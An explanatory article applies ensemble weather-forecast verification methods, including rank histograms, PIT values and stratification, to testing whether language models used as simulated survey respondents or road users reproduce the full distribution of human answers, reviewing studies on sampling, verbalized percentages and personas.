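# Testing whether AI models reproduce the full distribution of human behavior, with tools from ensemble weather forecasting

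## What it means to match a distribution of behavior

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models and other learned systems as stand-ins for people, for instance as respondents in a simulated survey or as the other drivers in a test of a self-driving car. Such a system can give the most common human answer every time and still misrepresent the people it imitates, because people's answers vary. Testing it means comparing the whole distribution of its behavior with that of human behavior. Weather forecasters have issued forecasts as distributions for decades and have already developed many of the tools needed for this comparison.

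Suppose a survey question has five ordered answers, numbered 1 to 5, and people choose them 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of the time. A "narrow" model chooses them 0, 10, 80, 10 and 0 percent of the time, and a "modal" model always gives the middle answer. Both models match the most common human answer and the human average, which are both 3. But the human answers have a variance of 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the narrow model and zero for the modal one. Neither model ever gives answers 1 or 5, which together make up 20 percent of the human answers.

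Grading the models by how often they guess right is even worse, because it ranks the three models in reverse order of how faithfully they reproduce the human population. Suppose each model has to guess the answer of a person picked at random. The modal model is right 40 percent of the time, and the narrow model 36 percent (0.8 × 0.4, plus 0.1 × 0.2 twice). A model that drew its guesses from the true human distribution would be right only 26 percent of the time.

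Real models show a similar pattern, though less neatly. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a large US survey. The models then predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26 percent of the respondents had neither agreed nor disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5 percent. On a three-point question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini put 86 percent of people in the middle category and 5 percent in the most confident one, which 43 percent of the respondents had chosen.

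GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had about a quarter of the variance of the real answers on both questions. Any attempt to predict individuals from six facts about them loses some variance, but a conventional statistical model using the same facts kept 71 and 83 percent of it. Huang and Lee also found that formal, survey-style prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents on the oversight question but made its overall distribution fit worse. Agreement with individuals and fidelity to the population are separate targets, and improving one can worsen the other.

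### Models as distributions

A policy is a rule, usually learned, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. It builds a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the RLHF Book's *Definitions* accordingly factors the probability of a text into conditional probabilities. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

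Given a survey question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, even if researchers look at only one. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that researchers can prompt the model repeatedly to reveal this distribution, then compare it directly with the distribution of human choices. If the software always picks the likeliest answer, however, even a model whose probabilities match those of humans perfectly will give only the most common human answer.

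Training shapes these probabilities in stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the model has to get frequencies right to predict well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning then pushes the model toward outputs that human or AI judges prefer, typically using pairs of responses in which a judge chose one and rejected the other. Learning from these choices doesn't require the model to match the true frequencies, which is part of why preference tuning tends to narrow what a model produces.

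### What forecasters do

Forecasters can't observe the present state of the atmosphere in every detail, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, very small errors in their picture of it can grow into large errors a few days later. They therefore run their computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The full set of runs is the ensemble, and each run is a member. According to the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?*, forecasters design the system so that every member is equally likely. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an ensemble consists of 51 forecasts, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*. One, the control, starts from the best available data, and the other 50 have small changes to the starting conditions and to the model itself. If 36 of the 51 put tomorrow's high above 25 degrees, the ensemble gives that event a chance of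 about 70 percent. The temperature then measured is the verifying observation.

Forecasters call an ensemble calibrated, or reliable, when its predicted distributions agree statistically with what occurs. Events given a 70 percent chance, for example, should happen 70 percent of the time. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) defines a forecast as calibrated if nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from the predicted distribution. This definition transfers well to models of human behavior, where a real person's answer should look like one more sample from the model. Rank histograms test this by counting how often the real outcome falls at each position among the sorted ensemble members.

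The terms line up as follows.

| Weather forecasting | Human behavior | In the five-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble member | One output sampled from the model | One answer drawn from the narrow model |
| Forecast case | Context: one situation put to people and model | The survey question |
| Verifying observation | One person's action | One respondent's answer |
| Climatology (the long-run record of outcomes) | Pooled distribution over all contexts | Answers to every question in the survey, taken together |

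### One outcome or many

The correspondence fails in one important way, which is that weather forecasters never observe the true distribution. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes each forecast case with a true distribution G, the forecaster's distribution F, and a single outcome x drawn from G. The ideal forecaster has F equal to G in every case. But the weather on a given day happens only once, so G stays hypothetical and forecasters have only F and x to work with.

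A single outcome usually reveals little about whether a predicted distribution is correct. Slides from the International Verification Methods Workshop (2007) state that one probability forecast is neither completely correct nor completely incorrect, unless the probability was exactly 0 or 100 percent. In the five-answer question, a middle answer from the one respondent is possible under the human distribution, the narrow model and the modal model, so it rules out none of them. An answer at either end of the scale refutes both the narrow and modal models, because they gave it zero probability. If the narrow model had put even 1 percent on each end, that answer would not have refuted it. Forecasters therefore collect many cases, and most of their tests evaluate an average over those cases.

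Many people, however, can answer the same question. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the share giving the middle answer has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a researcher can easily distinguish a true share of 40 percent from the narrow model's 80 percent. The human shares estimate G itself for that one context, so the researcher can measure how far the model's shares are from them. Meteorologists cannot make this comparison for a single day. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses survey data because they provide human answer distributions for known demographic groups. These distributions are still estimates, and they become less reliable as the groups get smaller.

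Other behavior is observed only once in each situation. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition for simulated road users, run by the self-driving car company Waymo. Entrants submit 32 simulated futures for each traffic scene, but there is only one real future to compare them with, because different drivers never faced precisely that scene. Weather forecasters have the same problem, so the evaluators need their methods.

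Spread also means something different in the two fields. Part of a weather ensemble's spread comes from ignorance, and better observations or models should shrink that part. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend the sharpest, meaning most concentrated, forecasts that are still calibrated. When people split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent across five answers, their disagreement is a fact about them, and improving the model should not make it disappear. Adding context to the question, such as the respondent's age and party, can narrow the target, because the model then has to match the answers of a smaller and perhaps more like-minded group.

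### Pooled match, conditional match and diversity

The conditional distribution is the distribution of answers within one context, and the pooled distribution combines the answers from all contexts. A model that matches every conditional distribution also matches the pooled distribution, provided each context has the same weight for the model as for people. But a model can match the pooled distribution and still be badly wrong within individual contexts, as two of the imaginary forecasters in Gneiting and colleagues show.

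Suppose each day's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, follows a bell curve with variance 1 around a center μ, and μ itself varies from day to day around zero, also with variance 1. Over many days the outcomes form a bell curve around zero with variance 1 + 1 = 2. A "climatological" forecaster issues this long-run curve, the climatology, every day regardless of the weather. A "sign-biased" forecaster issues a curve of the right width around −μ, so on a day centered at +2 the forecast is centered at −2. Because −μ varies in the same way as μ, both forecasters' forecasts reproduce the climatology perfectly when pooled over many days. The survey counterpart of the sign-biased forecaster would be a model that favors what people oppose and opposes what they favor, but whose overall percentages look correct. *Ensembles Lessons*, a training course from the University Corporation for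 Atmospheric Research (UCAR), advises that a match with climatology over a long period gives no useful information about forecast spread.

The same thing can happen within a single question if the groups who answer it differ. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example of a question with two options and two groups of equal size. Option A is preferred by 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, and the model reverses these percentages. The model matches people perfectly on average, since both choose A half the time, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Whether this counts as success depends on what the researcher defined as a context, and the model passes if only the national percentages matter.

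Very narrow contexts each contain too few people, so researchers usually settle for broader ones. *PolyAlign* (2026), a method for bringing model responses closer to human ones, sorts conversations into buckets by language, length, type of response and whether the exchange has one turn or several. It keeps only buckets with at least 20 human responses and compares the model with people within each bucket. This is stricter than one global comparison, but it still misses errors that cancel out within a bucket.

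A model's answers can be diverse without matching the human distribution. A model that gave each of the five answers 20 percent of the time would have a variance of 2, well above the human 1.2. A model that gave them 40, 20, 10, 10 and 20 percent of the time would also be wrong, even though it would have exactly the human entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options, because it uses the human percentages in a different order. Wu and Bodhwani add that a concentrated distribution is the right one where people agree. On Huang and Lee's vaccine-safety question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diverse but inaccurate predictions. Their variance was the highest of the three models and 1.64 times that of the real answers, largely because the model predicted that 34 percent of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when 4 percent did.

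### When a match is the aim

Simulated survey respondents are the clearest example, because surveys are meant to measure percentages. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, concludes that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are wrong especially often about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), finds that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. When answers are pooled, too much difference between groups can partly hide too little difference within them.

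For simulated road users, rare behavior may matter most. Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full distribution of human driving. Some entrants to the Waymo competition designed their systems to avoid collisions, but removing the close calls and crashes that distracted drivers have trims the tail of that distribution. A self-driving car tested only among careful simulated drivers gets an easier test than it will face on real roads.

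Some developers also want a model that represents a range of views to the public. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates three versions of this aim, and only one, distributional pluralism, requires the frequencies to match a population's. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains, if 70 percent of people hold an opinion, the model produces it 70 percent of the time. In the other two versions, a model lays out every reasonable position in a single response or takes on a particular perspective on request. A distributional test would be the wrong way to grade either of these.

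On factual questions, the aim is usually not to copy people. If 30 percent of people believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an assistant that said so 30 percent of the time would reflect the public's beliefs but be a poor source of information. A model playing simulated quiz contestants, though, should get the question wrong about that often.

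## Collecting the human sample and the model sample

A distributional test compares a sample of human answers with a sample of model answers. If researchers collect either sample badly, they can find a false mismatch or miss a real one, even with a good distance measure.

### Who is in the human sample

The reference population is the group of people whose behavior the model is supposed to reproduce, and it must be more specific than "Americans". The American Trends Panel, whose answers many language model studies use as human data, aims to represent adults living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), recruiters mail invitations to a random sample of home addresses and choose the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. In June 2026, 3,488 of the 4,069 panelists sampled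 took the survey, a response rate of 86 percent. But only 12 percent of people had answered the recruitment survey, 74 percent of those invited to the panel had agreed to join, and 40 percent of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent.

Survey organizations try to correct for this with weights, which set how much each respondent counts:

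share of answer k = (total weight of the respondents who chose k) ÷ (total weight of all respondents)

Pew bases each person's initial weight on their chance of recruitment, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on age, education, party, religion, voting and several other characteristics. The weights also correct for deliberate imbalances, such as the extra Asian adults in the June survey.

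Ignoring the weights can change the target a lot. Suppose half of 100 respondents come from a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, and 60 percent of that group answer yes, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The raw share of yes answers is 40 percent, but the weighted share is 24 percent (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20). A model that answered yes 24 percent of the time would be right, but would appear to be off by 16 points if compared with the raw data. Weighting also reduces precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 61 respondents in this example. Pew's margin of error for its 3,488 respondents, 1.8 percentage points, is about what a simple random sample of 3,000 would give.

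The human sample also has to exclude bots. Pew Research Center estimates that someone running five AI bot accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. The same person could earn about $22 a month on Pew's panel, which allows one account per person and sends out fewer than two surveys a month on average. If bots supplied the human data, a close match with a model would be very weak evidence that the model reproduces human behavior.

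### Repeated, unstable and leaked answers

Many datasets contain several answers from each person, and those answers are not independent. For example, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked 346 people how likely they were to read each of 26 books, which gives about 9,000 ratings. Keen readers give high ratings to many books, so 26 ratings from one person carry less information than single ratings from 26 people. If the ratings from one person have a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), the variance of the overall average is 1 + 25 × 0.2 = 6 times as large as for independent ratings, and the 9,000 ratings are about as informative as 1,500 independent ones. When researchers estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, they should therefore resample people, keeping each person's answers together.

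People also change their answers when asked again. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes each question's average and splits the remaining variance into four parts: a person's general tendency to answer high or low, their lasting view on the particular question, the effect of the occasion, and passing noise. Whether a model should reproduce this instability depends on the test. A survey's percentages include it, so a model has to reproduce it to match them. When the test is predicting individuals, the instability limits how accurate a model can be. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.7, even predictions based on exact knowledge of everyone's stable opinions would correlate at only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with the answers given on one day.

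Published surveys may also be in a model's training data, so a good match could partly reflect memorized answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, guarded against this by including a survey on the 2025 German election. The Llama models they tested and the training data of the OLMo models were released before the fieldwork, and the Qwen models shortly after it. The methods that did best on the 2017 German election also did best on the 2025 one, so memorized answers probably don't explain how the methods ranked.

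### Reading answer probabilities

Before a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "A", "B" and "C". Researchers can read off the probabilities of the answers and rescale them to total 1, which gives a whole distribution from a single call without sampling error. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, first add together variants of the same answer, such as "red" and "Red", and check how much probability the valid answers have in total. This check matters because rescaling can hide how much probability lies outside the valid answers. If "A" has a probability of 0.2, "B" has 0.1 and words like "I" and "The" have the other 0.7, rescaling gives a 67–33 split based on only 30% of the model's total probability.

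A model that starts with "I" or "The" may also give a different answer from the one its first-token probabilities favored. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported such mismatches in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Ahnert and colleagues supplied the words "My answer is" for the model and read the probabilities after them. This brought the results closer to human answers in the two German surveys but not in the two American ones. If a model reasons before answering, the probabilities read after one piece of reasoning apply only to that piece, while the model's overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced.

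A model can put nearly all its probability on valid answers and still divide it badly among them. Lovering and colleagues described to GPT-4o a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and had it complete a sentence about the color of a marble drawn blindly. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7 percent, when the right figure is 50.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini often favored the first option in the prompt regardless of the odds, while Llama-3.1-8B favored the second.

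Ahnert and colleagues measured how consistently a model answered when they reversed the options or replaced lettered options with full text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, answers taken from the first-token probabilities of their larger models scored 0.27. Answers scored 0.74 when the model was forced to write one of the valid options.

### Sampling many times

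The most direct method is to give the model the same prompt repeatedly, in separate conversations, and count the answers. This measures what a user would get, including any effects of reasoning and formatting. It needs many calls, though, because with only five samples each answer's share is a multiple of 20 percent.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less predictable. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). An 80–20 split becomes 94–6 at a temperature of 0.5 and 67–33 at a temperature of 2. At zero, the software always picks the most likely answer. Temperature never changes which answer is most likely, so adjusting it can't correct a model that favors the wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5 series doesn't let users change the temperature.

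Temperature may also have far too little effect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. In 200 separate calls it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. On some tasks of this kind, the odds between the top two answers were over a million to one, which is a natural logarithm of more than 14. A 70–30 split has log odds of only 0.85. Temperature divides the log odds, so it would have to be set to about 17 to produce that split, but the service's maximum is 2.

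Other tests also found that models have trouble sampling from a distribution. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests when each sample came from a separate call. When the models simulated people's heights, the standard deviation was between 1 and 6 cm, although the prompt specified 10 cm. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that reordering a list of options in the prompt changed which options models tended to choose, and that larger or more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, still had trouble sampling.

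Meister and colleagues used a form of sampling that takes less computation, in which the model writes 30 answers in a row, such as "ABBBAABD". These samples are not independent, because the model can use the earlier letters to balance the later ones. The resulting distribution may look reasonable even if 30 separate users would all get the same answer.

### Asking for percentages

Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of a group would give each answer. Its reply, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%", is called a verbalized distribution. This method tests how well the model can describe a population, and it avoids the sampling problem because it needs only one call. But the stated percentages need not match how often the model would give each answer itself.

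Meister and colleagues compared the methods on questions about politics, books and values around the world, using five models that simulated particular groups, such as Democrats or the people of one country. They scored the models by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the earlier five-answer example, the narrow model's distribution is 0.4 from the human one.

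| Source of the distribution | Average distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, verbalized distribution | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, answer probabilities adjusted by temperature | 0.273 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, answer probabilities as given | 0.550 |

GPT-4's unadjusted probabilities were much further from the human answers than a distribution that didn't depend on the question. All five models came closer to the human answers when they stated percentages than when they wrote 30 answers, which made the distance between 9 percent (GPT-3.5) and 44 percent (Claude 3 Opus) larger. Part of this gap comes from the method, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. This distance is called the noise floor.

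When Meister and colleagues asked people to guess how the groups had answered the questions on US opinion and books, the guesses were 0.250 from the truth, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized estimates. Stereotypes caused some of the models' errors. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models simulating Democrats gave the answer "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, while real Democrats gave it 33 percent of the time. Adding the group's real percentages on five similar questions to the prompt reduced these errors considerably, but it requires human data that researchers may not have.

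Ahnert and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eight methods across four surveys and ten open-weight models, with 32 million simulated responses. The models simulated individual respondents, and the researchers averaged the results within groups, such as women or the residents of one state. Compared with first-token probabilities, verbalized distributions reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one. For the 2016 US election, the improvement was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. Making the model choose a single valid option was the best method overall for predicting individual answers. Having the model reason before answering didn't consistently help.

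Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) also found that verbalized distributions were closest to the human ones in most cases, in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, five leading models averaged 80 with verbalized distributions and 64 with repeated sampling. The comparison was somewhat unfair to repeated sampling, because using only five draws makes a distribution coarser and a temperature of 0.7 makes it narrower. Telling the models which demographic group to imitate changed these averages by one point or less.

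### Describing is different from behaving

A model can describe a population accurately and still answer quite differently when it simulates a member of it. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) call the model's answer probabilities the "behavior distribution" and the percentages it states the "knowledge distribution". They had three models simulate people from 66 countries and regions on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to give.

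The two distributions also had different shapes. Across six models and three sets of questions, Liu and colleagues measured entropy on a scale from 0 (all probability on one answer) to 1 (equal probability on every answer). Human answers averaged 0.75. The models' answer probabilities were much too concentrated, averaging 0.32, while their verbalized distributions were slightly too even, at 0.85.

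A model that tends to give even percentages can score well by accident. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched OLMo-3.1-32B's verbalized distributions, Mongolia came second, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so near-even percentages fit them well.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a weighted average of the two distributions:

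balanced = w × behavior + (1 − w) × knowledge

They choose w so that the average usually keeps the behavior distribution's top answer while staying close to the verbalized percentages. Across the six models and three sets of questions, the top answer matched the model's behavior 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the verbalized distribution alone. The distance from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Under the balanced distribution, Mongolia fell from second to tenth.

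The balanced distribution is a better summary of the model, but a simulation that draws one answer at a time will still use the concentrated probabilities. Verbalized percentages may be enough for a researcher who only needs an estimate of public opinion. If the simulated people have to act, the test should sample their actions the same way the simulation will. The simulation could use ordinary software to draw answers at random from the verbalized percentages, and the test should then cover the model and the software together.

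### A control with known targets

A poor match with survey data could mean that the model doesn't know what people think, or that it can't produce varied answers in the right proportions. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by testing models on 448 problems whose correct distributions a computer can generate. Some problems name the distribution, such as a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of random events) with an average of 18. Others give a short program with random output, a list to shuffle, or a description of a random process, such as inspecting six components that each have a small chance of failing.

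For each problem, the researchers collected 100 independent samples from the model and compared them with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The model fails a problem if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Its KS@100 score is the percentage of problems it passes.

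This standard is lenient because, with these sample sizes, a model fails only when the gap is larger than about 22 percentage points. In the five-answer example, 30 percent of people choose answer 1 or 2, but the narrow model chooses them only 10 percent of the time. This 20-point gap is the narrow model's largest, so it would often pass. The modal model has a 30-point gap and would fail.

Even so, the highest score was 32.6 percent, from Nemotron-3 Super, an open-weight model from Nvidia. GPT-5.4 scored 15.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.7 percent. An ordinary random number generator passed every problem. With only two samples per problem, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both passed about 98 percent of the time, because almost any two plausible answers are consistent with the target. For the same reason, a handful of sensible-looking outputs is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces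 the full distribution of human behavior.

These scores are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for the text and programming problems raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 3.5 points, Qwen3-32B's by 2.3 and Nemotron-3 Super's by 1. Qwen3.5-35B didn't improve. Its reasoning included a fairly wide range of possible numbers, but its final answers tended to repeat the same one.

### One prompt many times, or many personas

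Researchers often get variation by changing who the model is supposed to be. A persona is a description of a person in the prompt, such as "a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town with 14 years of education". Prompting with many personas and resampling one persona measure different things. For numerical answers, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within personas + variance between the personas' averages

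Suppose half of a population averages 2 on a five-point scale and the other half averages 4, so the variance between the groups is 1. If the variance within each group is 0.5, the total is 1.5. A model that always answers 2 for the first group and 4 for the second reproduces the variance between groups but none of the variance within them. If it always answered about 1.8 and 4.2 instead, its total variance would be about 1.44, close to the human total, even though it would still have no variance within groups.

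Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a real case of this in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, using 31 facts about each person, including their personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each persona. The researchers used regression to estimate how much of the variance in answers the 31 facts explained, with the variance of the human answers set to 1.

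| | Explained by the persona | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's answers had 87 percent of the human variance, but the persona explained more than three times as much variance in them as it did in real people's answers, leaving much less for differences between people with the same profile. On whether most people can be trusted, the persona explained more variance than the human answers had in total. Weighting the respondents barely changed the pattern. The models' answers also remained more predictable than people's when the researchers assumed that half of the human variance was measurement error.

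Asking a model the same question again doesn't restore the missing differences. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the unexplained human variance. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question 50 times for each of 100 combinations of persona and question, and it gave the same answer every time for 57 of those combinations. GPT-4o's pooled answers were 0.46 from the real distribution, compared with 0.22 for a verbalized distribution. Using the survey's weights to draw the personas from actual respondents didn't help.

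Varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. If option order varied in the human survey, it should also vary in the model sample. Otherwise, the extra spread may come from the model's sensitivity to the prompt and have little to do with differences between people.

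The choice between the two kinds of sampling depends on who is being asked. If the question is for the whole country, the ensemble should contain one answer from each of many personas, drawn in proportions that match the population. If it is for people with a particular profile, the ensemble should contain repeated answers for that profile, and researchers should compare them with answers from real people who share it.

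Real people with the same profile differ from one another in fairly stable ways, so more variation within a persona isn't necessarily more realistic. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that standard personas made opinions on unrelated issues 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as they are among people. Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and longer life stories weakened these correlations, but mainly by adding noise. These changes reduced the consistency of a Qwen model's simulated people over ten days to between 33 and 59 percent of the human level.

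## Rank histograms and reliability diagrams

When each context has only one person's answer, researchers can use a rank histogram to check whether that answer looks like one more sample from the model. Meteorologists invented the method independently three times in 1996 and 1997, according to *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020).

### Building a rank histogram

1. Choose a context and draw n answers from the model, each in a separate conversation.
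2. Add one real person's answer and sort the n + 1 values from lowest to highest.
3. Record the rank of the person's answer, from 1 (below all the model's answers) to n + 1 (above all of them).
4. Repeat over many contexts and plot how often each rank occurs.

With nine model answers, a person's answer has ten possible ranks, and each rank should contain about 10 percent of the people if the model is right. If the person's answer and the nine model answers are independent draws from the same distribution, the person's answer is equally likely to be the lowest of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. Statisticians call such values exchangeable, which means that shuffling them doesn't change their joint probabilities. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a Google DeepMind weather model, uses the same argument.

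The distribution may change from one context to the next, as long as the model's matches people's each time. Researchers can therefore pool ranks from questions with different scales. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves the result for any single number computed from an outcome, so the test also works for the length of a written reply or the speed of a simulated driver. (For several answers at once, forecasters first reduce each set to one number.)

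The model's answers have to be independent of one another. If it writes them in a single sequence, as in some of the earlier tests, its histogram can be uneven even when its overall percentages are correct.

### Exact probabilities and tied answers

If researchers can read the model's probabilities directly, they don't need to draw samples. They can use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the model's cumulative probability F at the person's answer y:

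PIT = F(y)

A person whose income is at the 30th percentile of the model's distribution has a probability integral transform (PIT) value of 0.3. If the model is right, PIT values will be uniform between 0 and 1, so 30 percent of people will have a value below 0.3 and 80 percent below 0.8. The rank histogram is the version of this test for a finite ensemble.

Survey scales complicate matters because many answers tie. In the five-answer example, where people choose the answers 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of the time, even a perfect model would produce only the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give a randomized version that solves this:

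PIT = (probability of all lower answers) + V × (probability of the person's answer)

V is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each person. The narrow model from the first section gives these values.

| Answer | Share of people | Narrow model's probability | Randomized PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | Exactly 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | Between 0 and 0.1 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | Between 0.1 and 0.9 |
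| 4 | 20% | 10% | Between 0.9 and 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | Exactly 1 |

The lowest of the histogram's ten bars contains the 30 percent of people who gave answer 1 or 2, and the highest contains another 30 percent. The 40 percent who gave the middle answer are spread evenly over the eight bars between, at 5 percent each. The histogram is U-shaped, whereas a perfect model's would have 10 percent in every bar. With nine sampled answers instead of the exact probabilities, the end bars would shrink to about 25 percent each, because small random ensembles blur the pattern.

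The equivalent step for sampled answers is to break ties at random. *IRENE* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting rain over Italy, does this because rainfall is often exactly zero in both the forecast and the observation. The *Rank Histogram* tutorial for scores, a forecast evaluation library, instead divides each tied case evenly among the ranks it could occupy. Both methods give the same histogram on average, but breaking ties at random adds noise.

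Rank histograms do not work for answers without a natural order, such as religions, because the ranks would depend on the order in which the researcher listed the options. Researchers can test such answers one option at a time with a reliability diagram.

### What the shapes mean

A U shape usually means the ensemble is underdispersed, since too many people fall near the edge of the model's range or outside it. An overdispersed model produces a dome. For example, if a model gave each of the five answers 20 percent of the time, the bars would rise from 5 percent at the ends to 20 percent in the middle.

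A slope indicates bias. When the model's answers are too high, most people rank low among them, and the bars fall from left to right. The scores tutorial simulates 100,000 cases with ten members each, which gives 11 possible ranks, and a flat histogram has 9.1 percent of the outcomes in each. Forecasts that are too high by 0.3 standard deviations put 14.1 percent of the outcomes in the lowest rank and 5.5 percent in the highest. When the forecasts' standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.3, the lowest and highest ranks each hold about 14 percent, and when it is too large by the same factor, each holds 5.3 percent.

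Forecasting the climatology every day also produced a flat histogram in this simulation, but the average error score was 0.80, much worse than the 0.57 to 0.59 for the biased, narrow and wide forecasts. Similarly, a model that ignores personas and always answers with the national percentages would pass a test on a national sample.

### How a histogram can mislead

Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, showed that a flat histogram can also come from a model that is wrong in every context. The scores tutorial builds a similar case with three places whose temperatures follow the same bell curve. The forecasts for a city are half a standard deviation too low, those for a hill are too high by the same amount, and those for a valley have 1.3 times the right standard deviation. The city's histogram slopes up and the hill's slopes down. Averaging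 the two gives a shallow U, and adding the valley's dome-shaped histogram makes the total almost flat. When the tutorial weights the city's forecasts ten times as heavily as the others, the combined histogram slopes up.

Hamill also showed that a U shape can result from bias that changes with the circumstances, even if the ensemble has enough spread. Suppose people choose the five answers to one question 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the time, and reverse those percentages on a second question. A model that swaps the two distributions has the right variance on both questions. But people's answers rank too low among the model's on one question and too high on the other, so the pooled histogram has 17 percent in each end bar and 7 percent in the middle ones. Making the model's answers more varied would not address the bias that causes this U shape.

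Errors in the observations can also distort the rank histogram's shape. If people's answers include passing noise and the model reproduces only their stable opinions, the model will look underdispersed.

### Separate histograms for separate groups

Stratifying the test, by making a separate histogram for each kind of context, can reveal errors that cancel out when contexts are pooled. If the model is reliable, each histogram should be flat. *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence* (Bröcker and Bouallègue, 2020) applies this method to ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts for six European weather stations, using about 360 winter days at each.

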